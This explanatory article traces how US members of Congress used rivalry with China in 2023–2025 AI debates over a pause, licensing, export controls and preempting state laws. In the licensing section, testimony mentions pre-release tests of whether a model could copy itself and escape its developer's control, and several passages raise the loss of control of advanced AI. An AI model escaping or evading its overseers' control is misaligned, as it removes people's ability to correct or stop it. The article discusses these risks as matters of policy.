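# Competition with China in the US Congress's AI debates, 2023–2025

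## Who debated AI and China in Congress, and what is the race argument?

From 2023 to 2025, the United States Congress debated whether the law should govern the development of artificial intelligence (AI), and how strictly. Members and witnesses repeatedly raised competition with the People's Republic of China (PRC) and its ruling Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Many used the race framing, presenting AI policy as a contest that the United States must win and judging each proposal by its effect on the American lead. People who shared this framing wanted different policies. Some saw it as a reason not to impose new rules on American companies. Others wanted to keep American chips and money out of China, or wanted the United States to write safety rules that allies would adopt before China could offer its own.

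### The committees and their powers

On 10 January 2023, days into a new Republican majority, the House of Representatives voted to create a select committee on strategic competition between the United States and the CCP (the Select Committee). The House Republican Cloakroom's *Tuesday, January 10th, 2023* (2023) puts the tally at 365 to 65, with 219 Republicans and 146 Democrats in favour. All the opponents were Democrats, some of whom feared that a Republican-led panel would be too partisan, as Zengerle (2023) reported for Reuters in *New U.S. House creates committee focused on competing with China*.

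The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 11* (2023), which created the Select Committee, bars it from acting on any bill. The committee can investigate, hold hearings, recommend policy, and subpoena testimony and documents. The House renewed it on 3 January 2025 and changed its brief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025). The committee was originally told to investigate the CCP's progress and its competition with the United States. It is now told to recommend ways of "countering" the CCP's threats, so its members start from the premise that the CCP poses threats, which at least on paper they previously had to establish.

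Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican and former Marine intelligence officer, was the first chair. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, took over when Gallagher left Congress in April 2024. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, served throughout as ranking member, the minority party's most senior position.

The House Select Committee on the CCP cannot write laws, so it relies on other ways to influence legislation. Gallagher told a business audience in May 2023 that Washington overestimates how many people read its reports, and that he wanted his own to serve as "blueprints for legislative action" (*Select Committee on the CCP Leaders Address U.S. Chamber of Commerce*). Members can also introduce bills in their own names. At the committee's hearing on 25 June 2025, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, Moolenaar promoted his Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced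 AI chips. Krishnamoorthi announced a bill with Moolenaar to keep Chinese and Russian AI models out of the federal government. Other committees would have to take up both bills.

Three Senate standing committees, all able to write legislation, matter most to this history. Judiciary examined licensing. Commerce, which handles much of science and technology policy, worked on the 2025 proposal to suspend state AI laws. Armed Services oversees the Pentagon, and its cybersecurity subcommittee held the April 2023 hearing at which senators discussed a pause. Democrats chaired all three committees through the end of 2024, and Republicans chaired them from January 2025.

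None of the three committees has jurisdiction over export controls, the policy that members most often proposed for holding China back. The U.S. Senate's *Standing Rules of the Senate* assign export controls to the Banking Committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate* explains that committees ordinarily need every senator's agreement to share a bill, and that they negotiate the terms between them. A senator on Judiciary or Armed Services could therefore speak at length about chip exports to China but have no bill on the subject to vote on in committee.

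In a speech at CSIS, a Washington think tank, on 21 June 2023, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, argued that ordinary hearings were too slow for AI (CSIS, 2023). He formed a four-member AI working group with Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, both Republicans, and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat. Between September and December 2023, the group ran nine Insight Forums, which were closed meetings of senators and invited experts. It published a 31-page report, the Senate roadmap, on 15 May 2024 (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). The group had no special power over bills, and Axios noted on the day of the speech that committee chairs would still have to propose the legislation.

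### The policies in dispute

A pause is a temporary halt to training AI systems above a stated level. An open letter in March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months. Licensing would require developers to get the government's permission before building or releasing certain models, and it would have no end date.

Proposals for testing AI before release varied widely. Mark Beall, of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, asked Congress in June 2025 for a classified programme to measure the risks that people lose control of an advanced system or that someone turns it into a weapon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, wanted more money for federal testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office. Both proposals would give officials information. Krishnamoorthi went further at the same hearing and said that no company, American or Chinese, should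 release AI until "we know it is safe". Such a rule could keep a product off the market, so the worry about lost time applies to it far more than to a testing programme.

Export controls ban the sale of listed goods, such as advanced AI chips, to certain countries or require an export licence, which is unrelated to the licensing of AI models. The controls at the centre of these debates date from October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted semiconductor exports to China.

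Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can replace state rules with a national standard, or block them without replacing them. The state-law moratorium of 2025, a proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for a number of years, took the second approach. Someone can favour preemption and still want federal rules. Beall, for example, told the House Select Committee on the CCP that his ideal was preemption together with federal guardrails.

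### The race argument against restraint

Speakers seldom set out the argument in full. They tended to state one or two parts and leave the rest to the listener. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. China will not stop.
2. The proposed rule would slow American developers.
3. The gap between the two countries is small enough for that delay to change who leads.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the harm the rule prevents.

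The race argument concludes that Congress should reject the rule. It needs all four premises, and three of them depend on which rule is under discussion. For example, a pause slows developers by design, but a duty to publish test results might slow them very little. So showing that China is a serious competitor is not enough to support the argument against every bill. Later evidence will have to show whether the premises are true, but the June 2025 hearing illustrates what each one claims, because all four came up that morning.

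Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, made a version of the claim that China will not stop. He suspected that nobody in the PRC was holding a parallel conversation about AI's risks. The claim is ambiguous, since China might continue regardless of what Washington does, or only for as long as Washington continues. If the latter, an American halt on its own could still be a mistake, but an agreement could work. Beall wanted a narrow dialogue with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed close, provided that each side could verify what the other did. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, spoke of something like a Geneva convention. Interest in an agreement continued after 2025. In September 2026 Ro Khanna, by then the ranking member, convened a hearing to call for a US–China agreement on pacing AI development, as the House Select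 Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) announced.

The witnesses disagreed about whether attention to safety would cause delay. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suggested that safety and speed are conflicting values and asked to what extent attention to safety might cause the country to lose the race. Clark replied that airbags and seat belts had enlarged the market for cars, and that his company had so far seen no trade-off. Johnson asked Mahnken much the same question, and he answered "Absolutely". Neither witness gave a figure. Clark's analogy also leaves out delays from regulation. Buyers may well prefer reliable products, but a developer waiting for a government permit may still lose months.

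The premise about the gap depends on numbers more than the others do, and this hearing provided hardly any. If a rule delays American developers by six months, they would lose a four-month lead but keep most of a three-year one. Moolenaar said that the United States led in talent, research and infrastructure and that the lead was under "relentless pressure", but he did not say how long the lead was. Clark did say that China was multiple years from matching TSMC and ASML, the Taiwanese chipmaker and the Dutch machine builder behind the most advanced chips. The gap between the two countries' AI models, however, could be much shorter than the gap in chipmaking.

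How much a delay matters also depends on whether the race has a finish line. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, thought it does. He believed the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would probably become the century's superpower and set the rules for everyone else. If so, even a brief delay could lose the race. Mahnken described a competition lasting years and decades. In that case, a country that falls behind has time to catch up, and a delay of some months can be weighed like any other drawback. Yet Mahnken was the one who worried most about going too slowly.

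The remaining question is whether a Chinese lead would do more harm than a given rule would prevent. Krishnamoorthi warned that China would use human-level AI to "surveil and suppress us at every turn". If a Chinese lead would bring that, it outweighs most of the harm an ordinary consumer-protection rule prevents. The comparison is harder when the rule is meant to stop people from losing control of AI. Beall distinguished a commercial race with China from a race towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". An uncontrollable system would be dangerous whichever country built it, so an American lead would not protect against an accident by an American developer. American developers may be more careful, but the safety would then come from their care, which the rule was meant to ensure, rather than from their lead.

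### Other conclusions from the same rivalry

Opposing restraint on AI was only one reason speakers invoked the rivalry with China. Mahnken invoked it for that reason in his opening statement to the House Select Committee on the CCP, saying the United States could fail if it let its fears guide it and slowed down enough for China to overtake it.

Members also used the rivalry to argue for denying China chips and capital. At *Commanding Heights* (2023), a hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP on 26 July 2023, Gallagher compared American research to a bucket with massive holes in the bottom, into which the country kept pouring billions of dollars. He proposed plugging the holes with export controls, better research security and limits on American investment in China. Taylor (2023) reported in *China Select Committee Turning Attention to Technology Security* that Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi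 wrote to the Commerce Department soon afterwards to ask for tighter chip controls.

Schumer used the rivalry with China to argue for American AI rules. "If we don't set the norms for AI's proper uses, others will," he said in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, adding that the CCP might do so. He wanted the United States to develop guardrails that fit democracy and encourage other nations to use them.

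Some members and witnesses held views from more than one of these three camps. Schumer, in the same speech, opposed forcing companies to reveal their algorithms, partly because disclosure would help America's adversaries. When a member asked what Congress might get badly wrong, Mahnken put leaving everything to the free market first and overregulation second. Clark asked for both export controls and government testing in one five-minute statement. Members also used the rivalry to argue for other policies. Torres cited it in defence of tax credits for clean energy, since data centres need electricity, and Krishnamoorthi cited it in defence of skilled immigration and research grants. It is therefore hard to predict how a speaker would vote on an AI bill from their fear of China alone.

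Beall observed that a race depends on the relative speed of the two countries, and that the United States could accelerate while also slowing China down. If export controls do slow China, the American lead grows, and the United States can more safely adopt rules that delay its own developers somewhat. Effective controls would thus weaken the case against such rules, though Beall did not put it this way and wanted a good deal of deregulation. Nobody on the panel treated the controls as enough by themselves. Mahnken expected Chinese firms to improve regardless, and Beall cited an estimate that smugglers had moved 100,000 advanced chips into China in a single year.

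Schumer disputed the premise that rules must slow developers down. He argued that AI's development will slow or even halt if people do not believe that companies can innovate safely, so guardrails help the United States keep its lead. But his position also depends on other countries, because American rules can shape the world's use of AI only if those countries choose to copy them.

### Dates, March 2023 to December 2025

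| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Open letter asking for a pause |
| 19 April 2023 | Senate Armed Services subcommittee hearing on AI |
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI oversight |
| 21 June 2023 | Schumer's speech at CSIS |
| 26 July 2023 | Select Committee hearing on critical technologies |
| 13 September 2023 | First Insight Forum |
| 6 December 2023 | Ninth Insight Forum |
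| 15 May 2024 | Senate roadmap |
| 3 January 2025 | House renewal of the Select Committee |
| 16 April 2025 | Select Committee report on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek |
| 8 May 2025 | Senate Commerce hearing on the AI race |
| 22 May 2025 | House vote on the budget bill containing the state-law moratorium |
| 25 June 2025 | Select Committee hearing on AI |
| 1 July 2025 | Senate vote on the state-law moratorium |
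| 11 December 2025 | Presidential executive order on state AI laws |

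## How did senators use China to answer the 2023 call for a pause?

### What the signatories wanted

On 29 March 2023 Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many other technology figures made news by calling for a halt to training the most powerful AI systems. Their open letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. According to Fortune (2023), its founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The letter is dated 22 March, and the institute first circulated it under embargo.

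The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. They called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit compliance. Other AI research could continue, and the signatories wanted more work on making existing systems accurate and trustworthy.

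The signatories complained of an "out-of-control race" between AI laboratories, and their letter did not mention China. Within hours, members of Congress were describing a race between countries instead.

### Rounds's condition

Mike Rounds, the top Republican on the Senate's AI caucus and later a member of Schumer's working group, told Fox News the same day that he opposed a pause unless the CCP "is prepared to show evidence that they're going to do the same thing". Otherwise, he said, the United States would hold itself back for six months while China carried on, and could end up at a "six months to a year disadvantage". He also doubted that anyone could enforce a pause on foreign competitors. Still, he called the signatories "really bright people" and wanted to hear what they hoped to accomplish in six months.

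Taken literally, this position means Rounds would accept a joint pause if there was evidence that China was keeping to it. The signatories had also asked for a verifiable pause that included all key actors. The disagreement was over what to do if some of those actors refused. The signatories wanted governments to step in, but did not say which governments, or whether one should act alone. Rounds objected to a moratorium imposed by the US government alone, which would leave Chinese laboratories free to continue.

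Rounds's estimate of how far a pause would set the United States back is less convincing. A six-month halt leaves a country six months behind only if the two countries start level. Three weeks later Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told Rounds's subcommittee that the United States was the global leader in AI. The signatories had asked for a pause of "at least" six months, so Rounds had some reason to allow for a longer delay, but he did not estimate the American lead.

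Other members were divided, but not along party lines. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in the House, agreed with Rounds that adversaries would keep developing AI even if the US paused. Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, and JD Vance, then a Republican senator from Ohio, both thought the warnings called for caution. Vance was inclined to trust Musk and Wozniak because "these guys know what they're talking about".

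### The hearing of 19 April 2023

The Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee met on 19 April to discuss the Pentagon's use of AI. Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, chaired it, and Rounds was the ranking member. The witnesses were Matheny; Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir; and Josh Lospinoso, chief executive of the cybersecurity company Shift5. Nobody on the panel spoke in favor of the letter. Sankar urged the Pentagon to buy more commercial software, and Lospinoso urged it to spend more on the cybersecurity of its weapons, so each was recommending the kind of thing his company sells.

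Rounds began with his own view that "the greater risk is taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript *The State of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications* (2023). He then asked whether anyone could expect competitors to take a break, and what would happen if the United States slowed down while the rest of the world continued. The second question applies only if nobody else stops. All three witnesses opposed a pause and together gave four reasons, not all of which depend on China.

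Matheny's main reason was that he thought it "close to impossible" to broker an international pause that anyone could verify. He did not explain why, and Rounds did not ask. As a former assistant director of national intelligence, Matheny had relevant experience, but some of his own proposals suggest that verification was a problem governments could work on. In his written statement, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Matheny suggested making companies report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs above 10²⁷ bit operations and models with more than 100 billion parameters. He also wanted intelligence agencies to learn more about foreign computing infrastructure, and he wanted research on controls inside chips that would stop people from developing large models without security safeguards. Anyone checking a pause would want much the same tools, though they would not make an agreement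 with Beijing easy, and Matheny described the chip controls as a "moon shot".

The witnesses also argued that a pause would give rivals time. Sankar asked what would be different in "five months and 29 days", apart from the advantage handed to the adversary. Lospinoso expected adversaries to keep developing while the United States fell behind in cybersecurity and military applications. Neither said how large the American lead was. Lospinoso came closest, citing a national commission's 2021 warning that China would overtake the United States within a decade if trends continued, but a forecast over a decade is little help in judging the effect of a six-month pause.

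The military version of this worry is also a poor objection to the letter. Sankar complained that the armed forces could not use any leading language model on their secret networks. Lospinoso said that most major weapons systems were not ready for AI, because the Pentagon struggled to get even simple data out of them. The Pentagon could have worked on both problems during a halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4.

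A third worry was who would set the world's norms for AI. Sankar pointed out that China requires generative models to display socialist characteristics, and he did not want such models to become the global standard. Lospinoso feared that a country that stopped developing AI would give up its leadership on ethics. Matheny also wanted democracies to lead, but he thought American guardrails would help win over allies. If he was right, concern about norms is a reason to write rules, much as Schumer argued two months later. It is a reason to oppose a pause only if influence depends on having the newest model, since American companies could have kept selling GPT-4 and less powerful models during a pause.

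Finally, Matheny and Sankar doubted that anyone knew how to use a pause. This seems the strongest of the four objections, and it doesn't depend on China. Even if Beijing had agreed to pause too, someone would still have had to specify what the laboratories and regulators would finish before training resumed.

### What the coverage left out

The witnesses who rejected a pause supported regulation. Matheny called for "a licensing regime" that would let the government stop developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability, and require security guarantees before anyone deployed them. When Rounds compared AI to an aircraft's autopilot at the end of the hearing, Matheny said that current systems were more like co-pilots in training, and that the country needed licensing so that they would eventually earn "a pilot's license". Sankar said he would welcome a regulatory approach,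 and Lospinoso said regulation was needed, "unfortunately". Manchin asked all three to send ideas within 30 to 60 days to help the subcommittee start on legislation.

Matheny also gave an argument for a pause. When Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, asked what kept the witnesses up at night, Matheny said he feared new cyber weapons and bioweapons, most likely built with AI models stolen from the United States or with American technology. He said the strongest argument for a pause was that American laboratories needed to "get their cybersecurity together" so that adversaries would be less likely to steal their models. After technical problems noted in the transcript, Manchin moved on to data management, and nobody took up Matheny's point.

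Matheny's remark deserved a follow-up, because it shows that fear of China did not have to lead to the conclusion Rounds drew. If China can steal an American model, a faster American laboratory also produces better models for China to steal. The size of the American lead then depends partly on how well the laboratories guard their work, and a delay spent on security could protect more of the lead than it gives up. Matheny did not recommend a pause, however, and the security requirements he did recommend for Pentagon contracts might achieve the same protection without one.

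Press coverage conveyed little of this. Fox News's report on the hearing opened with the danger that a pause would help China. It said that senators and witnesses preferred regulation to a halt, and it mentioned Matheny's call for licensing towards the end, but it left out his remark about theft. TechTarget's *U.S. senator says pausing AI development a risk to U.S.* omitted both the call for licensing and the remark about theft. TechTarget also reported Matheny as saying that a pause would interrupt work on ethical standards and federal policy. In the transcript, he said only that it was unclear how the country would use a pause, and whether it could do so in a way that let democracies lead on norms. The difference matters because the signatories had wanted the time for writing safety standards.

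### Blumenthal and Booker, 16 May 2023

Four weeks later, a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, made the China argument while chairing a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had signed the letter. The Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that the letter came up only near the end, when Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked whether its call for a six-month moratorium on "any further AI development" was right.

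Marcus corrected Hawley, saying that the letter concerned only systems like a future GPT-5 and that its signatories wanted more research on trustworthy AI. Even so, he said he had taken it "spiritually, not literally". He wanted to hold back deployment to something like 100 million people until outsiders had reviewed a system's safety. Altman, who had proposed licensing earlier in the hearing, preferred safety standards to a fixed-length pause and asked what would happen after the six months. Montgomery was not sure that a pause was practical. None of the three mentioned China in answering Hawley.

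Blumenthal answered the call for a pause by saying that "the world won't wait" and that adversaries were moving ahead. He favoured "safeguards and protections" but said he would be very worried about "a flat stop sign". He offered no evidence about those adversaries, and had said earlier in the hearing that the subcommittee would not deal with national security threats that day. As a member of Armed Services, he had attended classified briefings on AI, so he may have known more than he could say in public.

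Altman had just said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. The leading American developer therefore did not expect to train its next major model during the proposed pause. A pause might still have stopped OpenAI from training a model between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and it would have bound competitors who were trying to catch up. But the loss to the American frontier looks smaller than Rounds's six months to a year, a point no senator raised.

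Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, was blunter. "There will be no pause," he said, because no enforcement body could force one. Schmitt had used almost the same words in April. The prediction was reasonable, and Marcus agreed with it, but it is an odd argument against a pause, because Congress can create enforcement bodies and senators had spent much of that morning discussing whether to create one for AI.

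### Would the argument defeat a joint pause?

The claim that China would gain time applies to a pause that only Americans observe. It would fail if Chinese laboratories stopped too and the United States could check that they had. The case against a joint pause therefore depends on whether verification is possible, and the only judgement on that came from Matheny, who did not explain it. Marcus instead proposed limiting mass deployment, which would let research continue. He thought research was necessary "to keep pace with our foreign rivals". His limit could still reduce companies' revenue, and it might worry Sankar, who cared about whose AI the world uses.

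The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, answered the China objection two days after the news broke, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It argued that a pause would affect only the few developers able to train such large models, which it suggested defining by the amount of computation used in training, and that six months was too short for others to catch up. It also argued that nobody "wins" by building a system that people may be unable to control. It cited the precedent of recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, when scientists halted some experiments and met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on rules for resuming safely.

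The point about control, which is similar to one Beall made in 2025, is serious, and Rounds did not address it. Asilomar is weaker support for a pause, because it shows that scientists can agree to stop, whereas Rounds was concerned about a rival government with military reasons to continue.

In its reply about timing, the institute said that rivals could not catch up in six months, but it also admitted that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". So the pause would either end with much of that work unfinished or run past the six months covered by the institute's assurance about rivals. An extended pause would need Chinese participation far more than a short one. The institute hoped that even a short pause would build the political will for longer-term measures. That is possible, but it is a much smaller benefit than the letter seemed to offer.

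### Calls to slow down in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a more ambitious statement, which proposed a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. More than 134,000 people have signed it, compared with about 32,000 for the 2023 letter. In Congress, however, the AI moratorium that came to a vote in 2025 was a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

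Interest in slowing down AI grew in the autumn of 2026. Members returned from recess to urgent warnings about losing control of AI but agreed little on whether or how to intervene, AFP reported in eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). John Thune, the Republican majority leader, wanted guardrails against the more serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead", according to *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026). Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

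On 23 September seventeen Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, asked Trump to seek a formal agreement on AI with Xi Jinping, China's leader, and to consider a mutual pause, IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported. This was close to what Rounds had said he would need. Matheny had thought verification close to impossible, but the senators wanted the two governments to discuss technical ways of checking compliance. They cited American and Soviet nuclear agreements as evidence that rivals can verify each other's promises. They also said that Congress should strengthen safeguards at home without waiting for a deal. A few days earlier, a group of House Democrats had asked for sustained talks with China on AI safety. Schumer, meanwhile, was pressing Trump to restrict China's access to American chips.

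In December Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate pause on the most advanced models, on new data centres and on sales of powerful chips to China, in an interview with Popli (2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). She also proposed a joint congressional committee on AI safety, modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. She presented the plan as a matter of national security, the same ground on which Rounds had opposed a pause in 2023. The chip ban could partly meet his objection even without any agreement from Beijing, but only if export controls work and China cannot do much with the chips it already has or makes itself.

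## Did competition with China count against licensing AI models?

Few of the senators who thought a pause would help China made the same argument against licensing, although a developer waiting for a permit also loses time. Licensing was a main subject of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearings that Blumenthal chaired from May 2023, with Hawley as ranking member, and China came up at every one held that year. But the senators who had doubts about licensing mostly worried about whether a new federal agency would be competent and whose interests it would end up serving.

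### What Altman proposed

On 16 May 2023 Altman asked Congress to consider licensing and testing requirements for AI models above a certain level of capability. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee record, he listed three measures when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, pressed for specifics. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. A model would have to pass safety tests before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent experts would audit whether the model met the standards.

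Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which models the law should cover. Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though regulators would have to adjust it as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as influencing a person's behaviour or beliefs, or helping to create new biological agents. Start-ups, individual researchers and open-source developers with less capable models would face lighter rules.

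It is unclear which models this licensing would have covered. Altman told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that it was meant for the far more powerful systems he expected later, not for what models could do at the time. Yet he had told Hawley that the models' ability to manipulate and persuade people was one of his greatest concerns, with an election coming the next year. If persuasion was the test, GPT-4 might have needed a licence already. The burden on American companies would have depended heavily on where Congress drew this line.

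### The reaction in May 2023

Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, the full committee's top Republican, was among the strongest supporters of licensing. He pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and he wanted an agency that could put a careless AI developer out of business. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had concluded that Congress could never keep up with technology and that an agency was essential. Marcus agreed, and wanted developers to show that a model's benefits outweighed its harms before releasing it widely, much as drug makers must.

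Montgomery did not want a new agency. IBM favoured rules for particular uses of AI, enforced by existing regulators, although she accepted that some tools might need a licence. She worried about delaying regulation of harms that AI was already causing, not about losing time to a foreign rival.

Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme for something as vast as AI, but by the end of her questions she was asking how to design one. Hawley said that agencies usually "get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and he preferred to let people sue AI companies that harmed them. Blumenthal warned that an agency without enough money and scientific expertise would be no match for the companies' scientists. None of the three cited China as a reason for these doubts.

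Five people mentioned China that morning. Hawley named it in passing as another place where AI was advancing, and Blumenthal put off discussing the threat from adversaries. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, complained that Beijing wanted AI to reinforce the Chinese Communist Party's values, and asked what kind of regulation would protect democracy. Graham told Altman that an international body would never get AI right without dealing with "the China part of it".

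Only Altman, the leading advocate of licensing, described competition with China as a possible drawback. He wanted a new agency, but when Welch asked about its perils, he said it could slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He also said it could impose a regulatory burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not.

Altman's proposal for protecting start-ups increases the risk of falling behind China. He wanted the regulatory pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, but the American lead over China depends on those companies, and a licensing threshold that spares start-ups would put all of the delay on them. The delay might still be small, because OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it, and a licence that required similar tests would add little if the agency worked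 quickly. Blumenthal's worry about expertise therefore matters for competition with China too, since an agency without enough scientists would probably be slow.

### Room for stricter rules

All three witnesses at the hearing on 25 July 2023 wanted more regulation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for a rule that new models pass safety tests before release, including tests by outside experts and national security officials (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). He did not call this licensing, but a company whose model failed would be in much the same position as one refused a licence. He did not mind whether a new or an existing agency ran the system. He wanted it in place by 2025 or 2026, because he thought that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks.

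Amodei also said that if the United States secured the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the models on companies' servers, it would have "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies" without losing its lead to adversaries. Beall's testimony two years later implied something similar.

The supply-chain measures might not work soon enough. Amodei thought that moving chip production to the United States might take five to seven years, and he expected dangerous models to arrive well before then. Export controls can take effect sooner than a factory can open, but he did not estimate how much time they would gain.

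Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of modern AI, called for licences. Developers would have standard duties to evaluate and reduce potential harm, independent auditors would check them, and governments would restrict systems with unacceptable risks. Bengio wanted every country to follow some basic safety rules, because otherwise a rogue developer could move to one that had none. "We need to agree with China on these safety measures," he said. But he wanted to develop defences against rogue AI only with allies and to keep some of that research classified.

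Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported licensing and a national agency, and said there was "no real trade-off between safety and innovation". He discussed China in answer to a separate question from Blumenthal, about which countries came closest to the United States in AI. Russell named Britain first and said that "we have slightly overstated the level of threat" that China currently presented. On a visit the month before, he had found Chinese developers mostly building inferior copies of American systems, though they were strong in face and voice recognition, which state security agencies bought. He added that China intended to lead the world in AI and probably invested more public money in it than the United States.

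A long American lead helps the case for licensing, although Russell did not make that argument. But he was describing China in mid-2023, and Congress would have been writing a rule to last for years.

### Would developers move abroad?

On 12 September 2023 the subcommittee heard from two companies. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called licensing "indispensable in certain high risk scenarios", though not enough to deal with every harm (Miller 2023, *Transcript*). He mostly wanted to require a licence for deploying a model rather than for training one. Developers might also have to tell an independent authority when a large training run began and ended.

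Smith compared licensing to the certification Boeing needs for a new aircraft before an airline can fly it. To keep the government from slowing everything down, he suggested common industry standards and coordination between countries as well as national regulation. He admitted that it was hard to decide which models should need a licence. A small model built at a university might help someone design a virus, so a rule limited to the largest models could miss it. A broader rule might require licences from people who did not need them, or be so difficult that only a few big companies could comply.

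William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, was more cautious. He accepted stricter licensing for AI services in high-risk sectors, such as a system that chooses medical procedures. But he opposed trying to control who creates models, saying that "if people can't create them here, they'll create them somewhere else." He wanted the best developers to stay in the United States and feared that the "regulatory climate" might drive them out.

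Dally did not say that developers would go to China, and he gave no example of one leaving any country because of AI rules. His argument also has little force against the licence that Smith preferred, because a company that needs a licence to offer its model to Americans would need it wherever it trained the model. Dally himself thought governments could effectively regulate how people deploy and use models. Moving abroad would help a company more if it planned to sell elsewhere, or to publish an open-weight model that Americans could download.

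Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought the greater danger was doing too little. He called audits, assessments and certifications "half measures", because companies turn them into box-checking exercises and keep the business models that cause the harm. A licence could fail in the same way if it required only paperwork. Hartzog wanted firm duties towards the people whose data companies use, and outright bans on practices such as predictive policing. When the discussion turned to keeping dangerous technology from other countries, he said the United States should not want to run a race to violate human rights.

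### Licensing and export controls in one plan

By the September hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley had circulated a framework for legislation. As Blumenthal described it, companies doing high-risk AI development would need a licence, and an independent body with AI expertise would work with other agencies to enforce the law. Companies would have to disclose the limits of their models and tell people when they were dealing with AI, and they would be liable for harms such as breaches of privacy and civil rights. The national security part was meant to avoid "enabling China or Russia", and Blumenthal said it called for export controls, sanctions and other legal restrictions.

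So the framework put licensing and export controls in a single plan. Blumenthal compared this to nuclear policy, in which the United States cooperates with some adversaries on safety but does everything it can to avoid helping their nuclear programmes. Hawley showed even more clearly that hostility to China need not mean leniency towards American companies. At the July hearing he wanted to decouple the AI supply chain from China wherever possible. In September he told Smith that Microsoft should leave China, and at the same hearing pressed him to keep children off the company's chatbot.

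Smith suggested a way for licensing and export controls to work together. The United States might let Nvidia export chips to a country that raised some concerns, but only for use in the data centre of a trusted, licensed company. That company would have to know its customers, and certain uses would be prohibited. A domestic licence would then help American officials decide where chips could safely go.

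Dally disagreed with the premise. He said that no country controlled a choke point in AI, and that foreign customers who could not buy American chips would buy others. Programmers would then write their software for those chips, and the United States would lose its lead. If he was right, export controls would not provide the breathing room that Amodei hoped for, and supporters of licensing would have to justify it despite any delay it caused. Nvidia had an obvious interest in selling chips, but Smith had an interest too, since Microsoft could afford a licensing process more easily than a new competitor could. The framework shows that the two senators saw no contradiction between controlling China's access to AI and licensing American developers, but it does not show that the controls would make up for delays from licensing.

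### The 2024 hearing and the later bills

Blumenthal had hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, but he was still calling the framework a draft on 17 September 2024. That day, the subcommittee heard from former employees of large AI companies and Helen Toner, a Georgetown University policy researcher and former OpenAI board member. Blumenthal listed licensing first among the framework's principles. Toner did not include it in her six recommendations (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). She proposed transparency requirements, research on measuring AI and making it safe, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and clearer liability. She called these first steps that would "in no way impede further innovation".

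Toner said AI companies often called regulation premature because the science was too new. She found this alarming because the same companies admitted they did not know how to make such systems safe. David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, hoped the senators' framework would become law.

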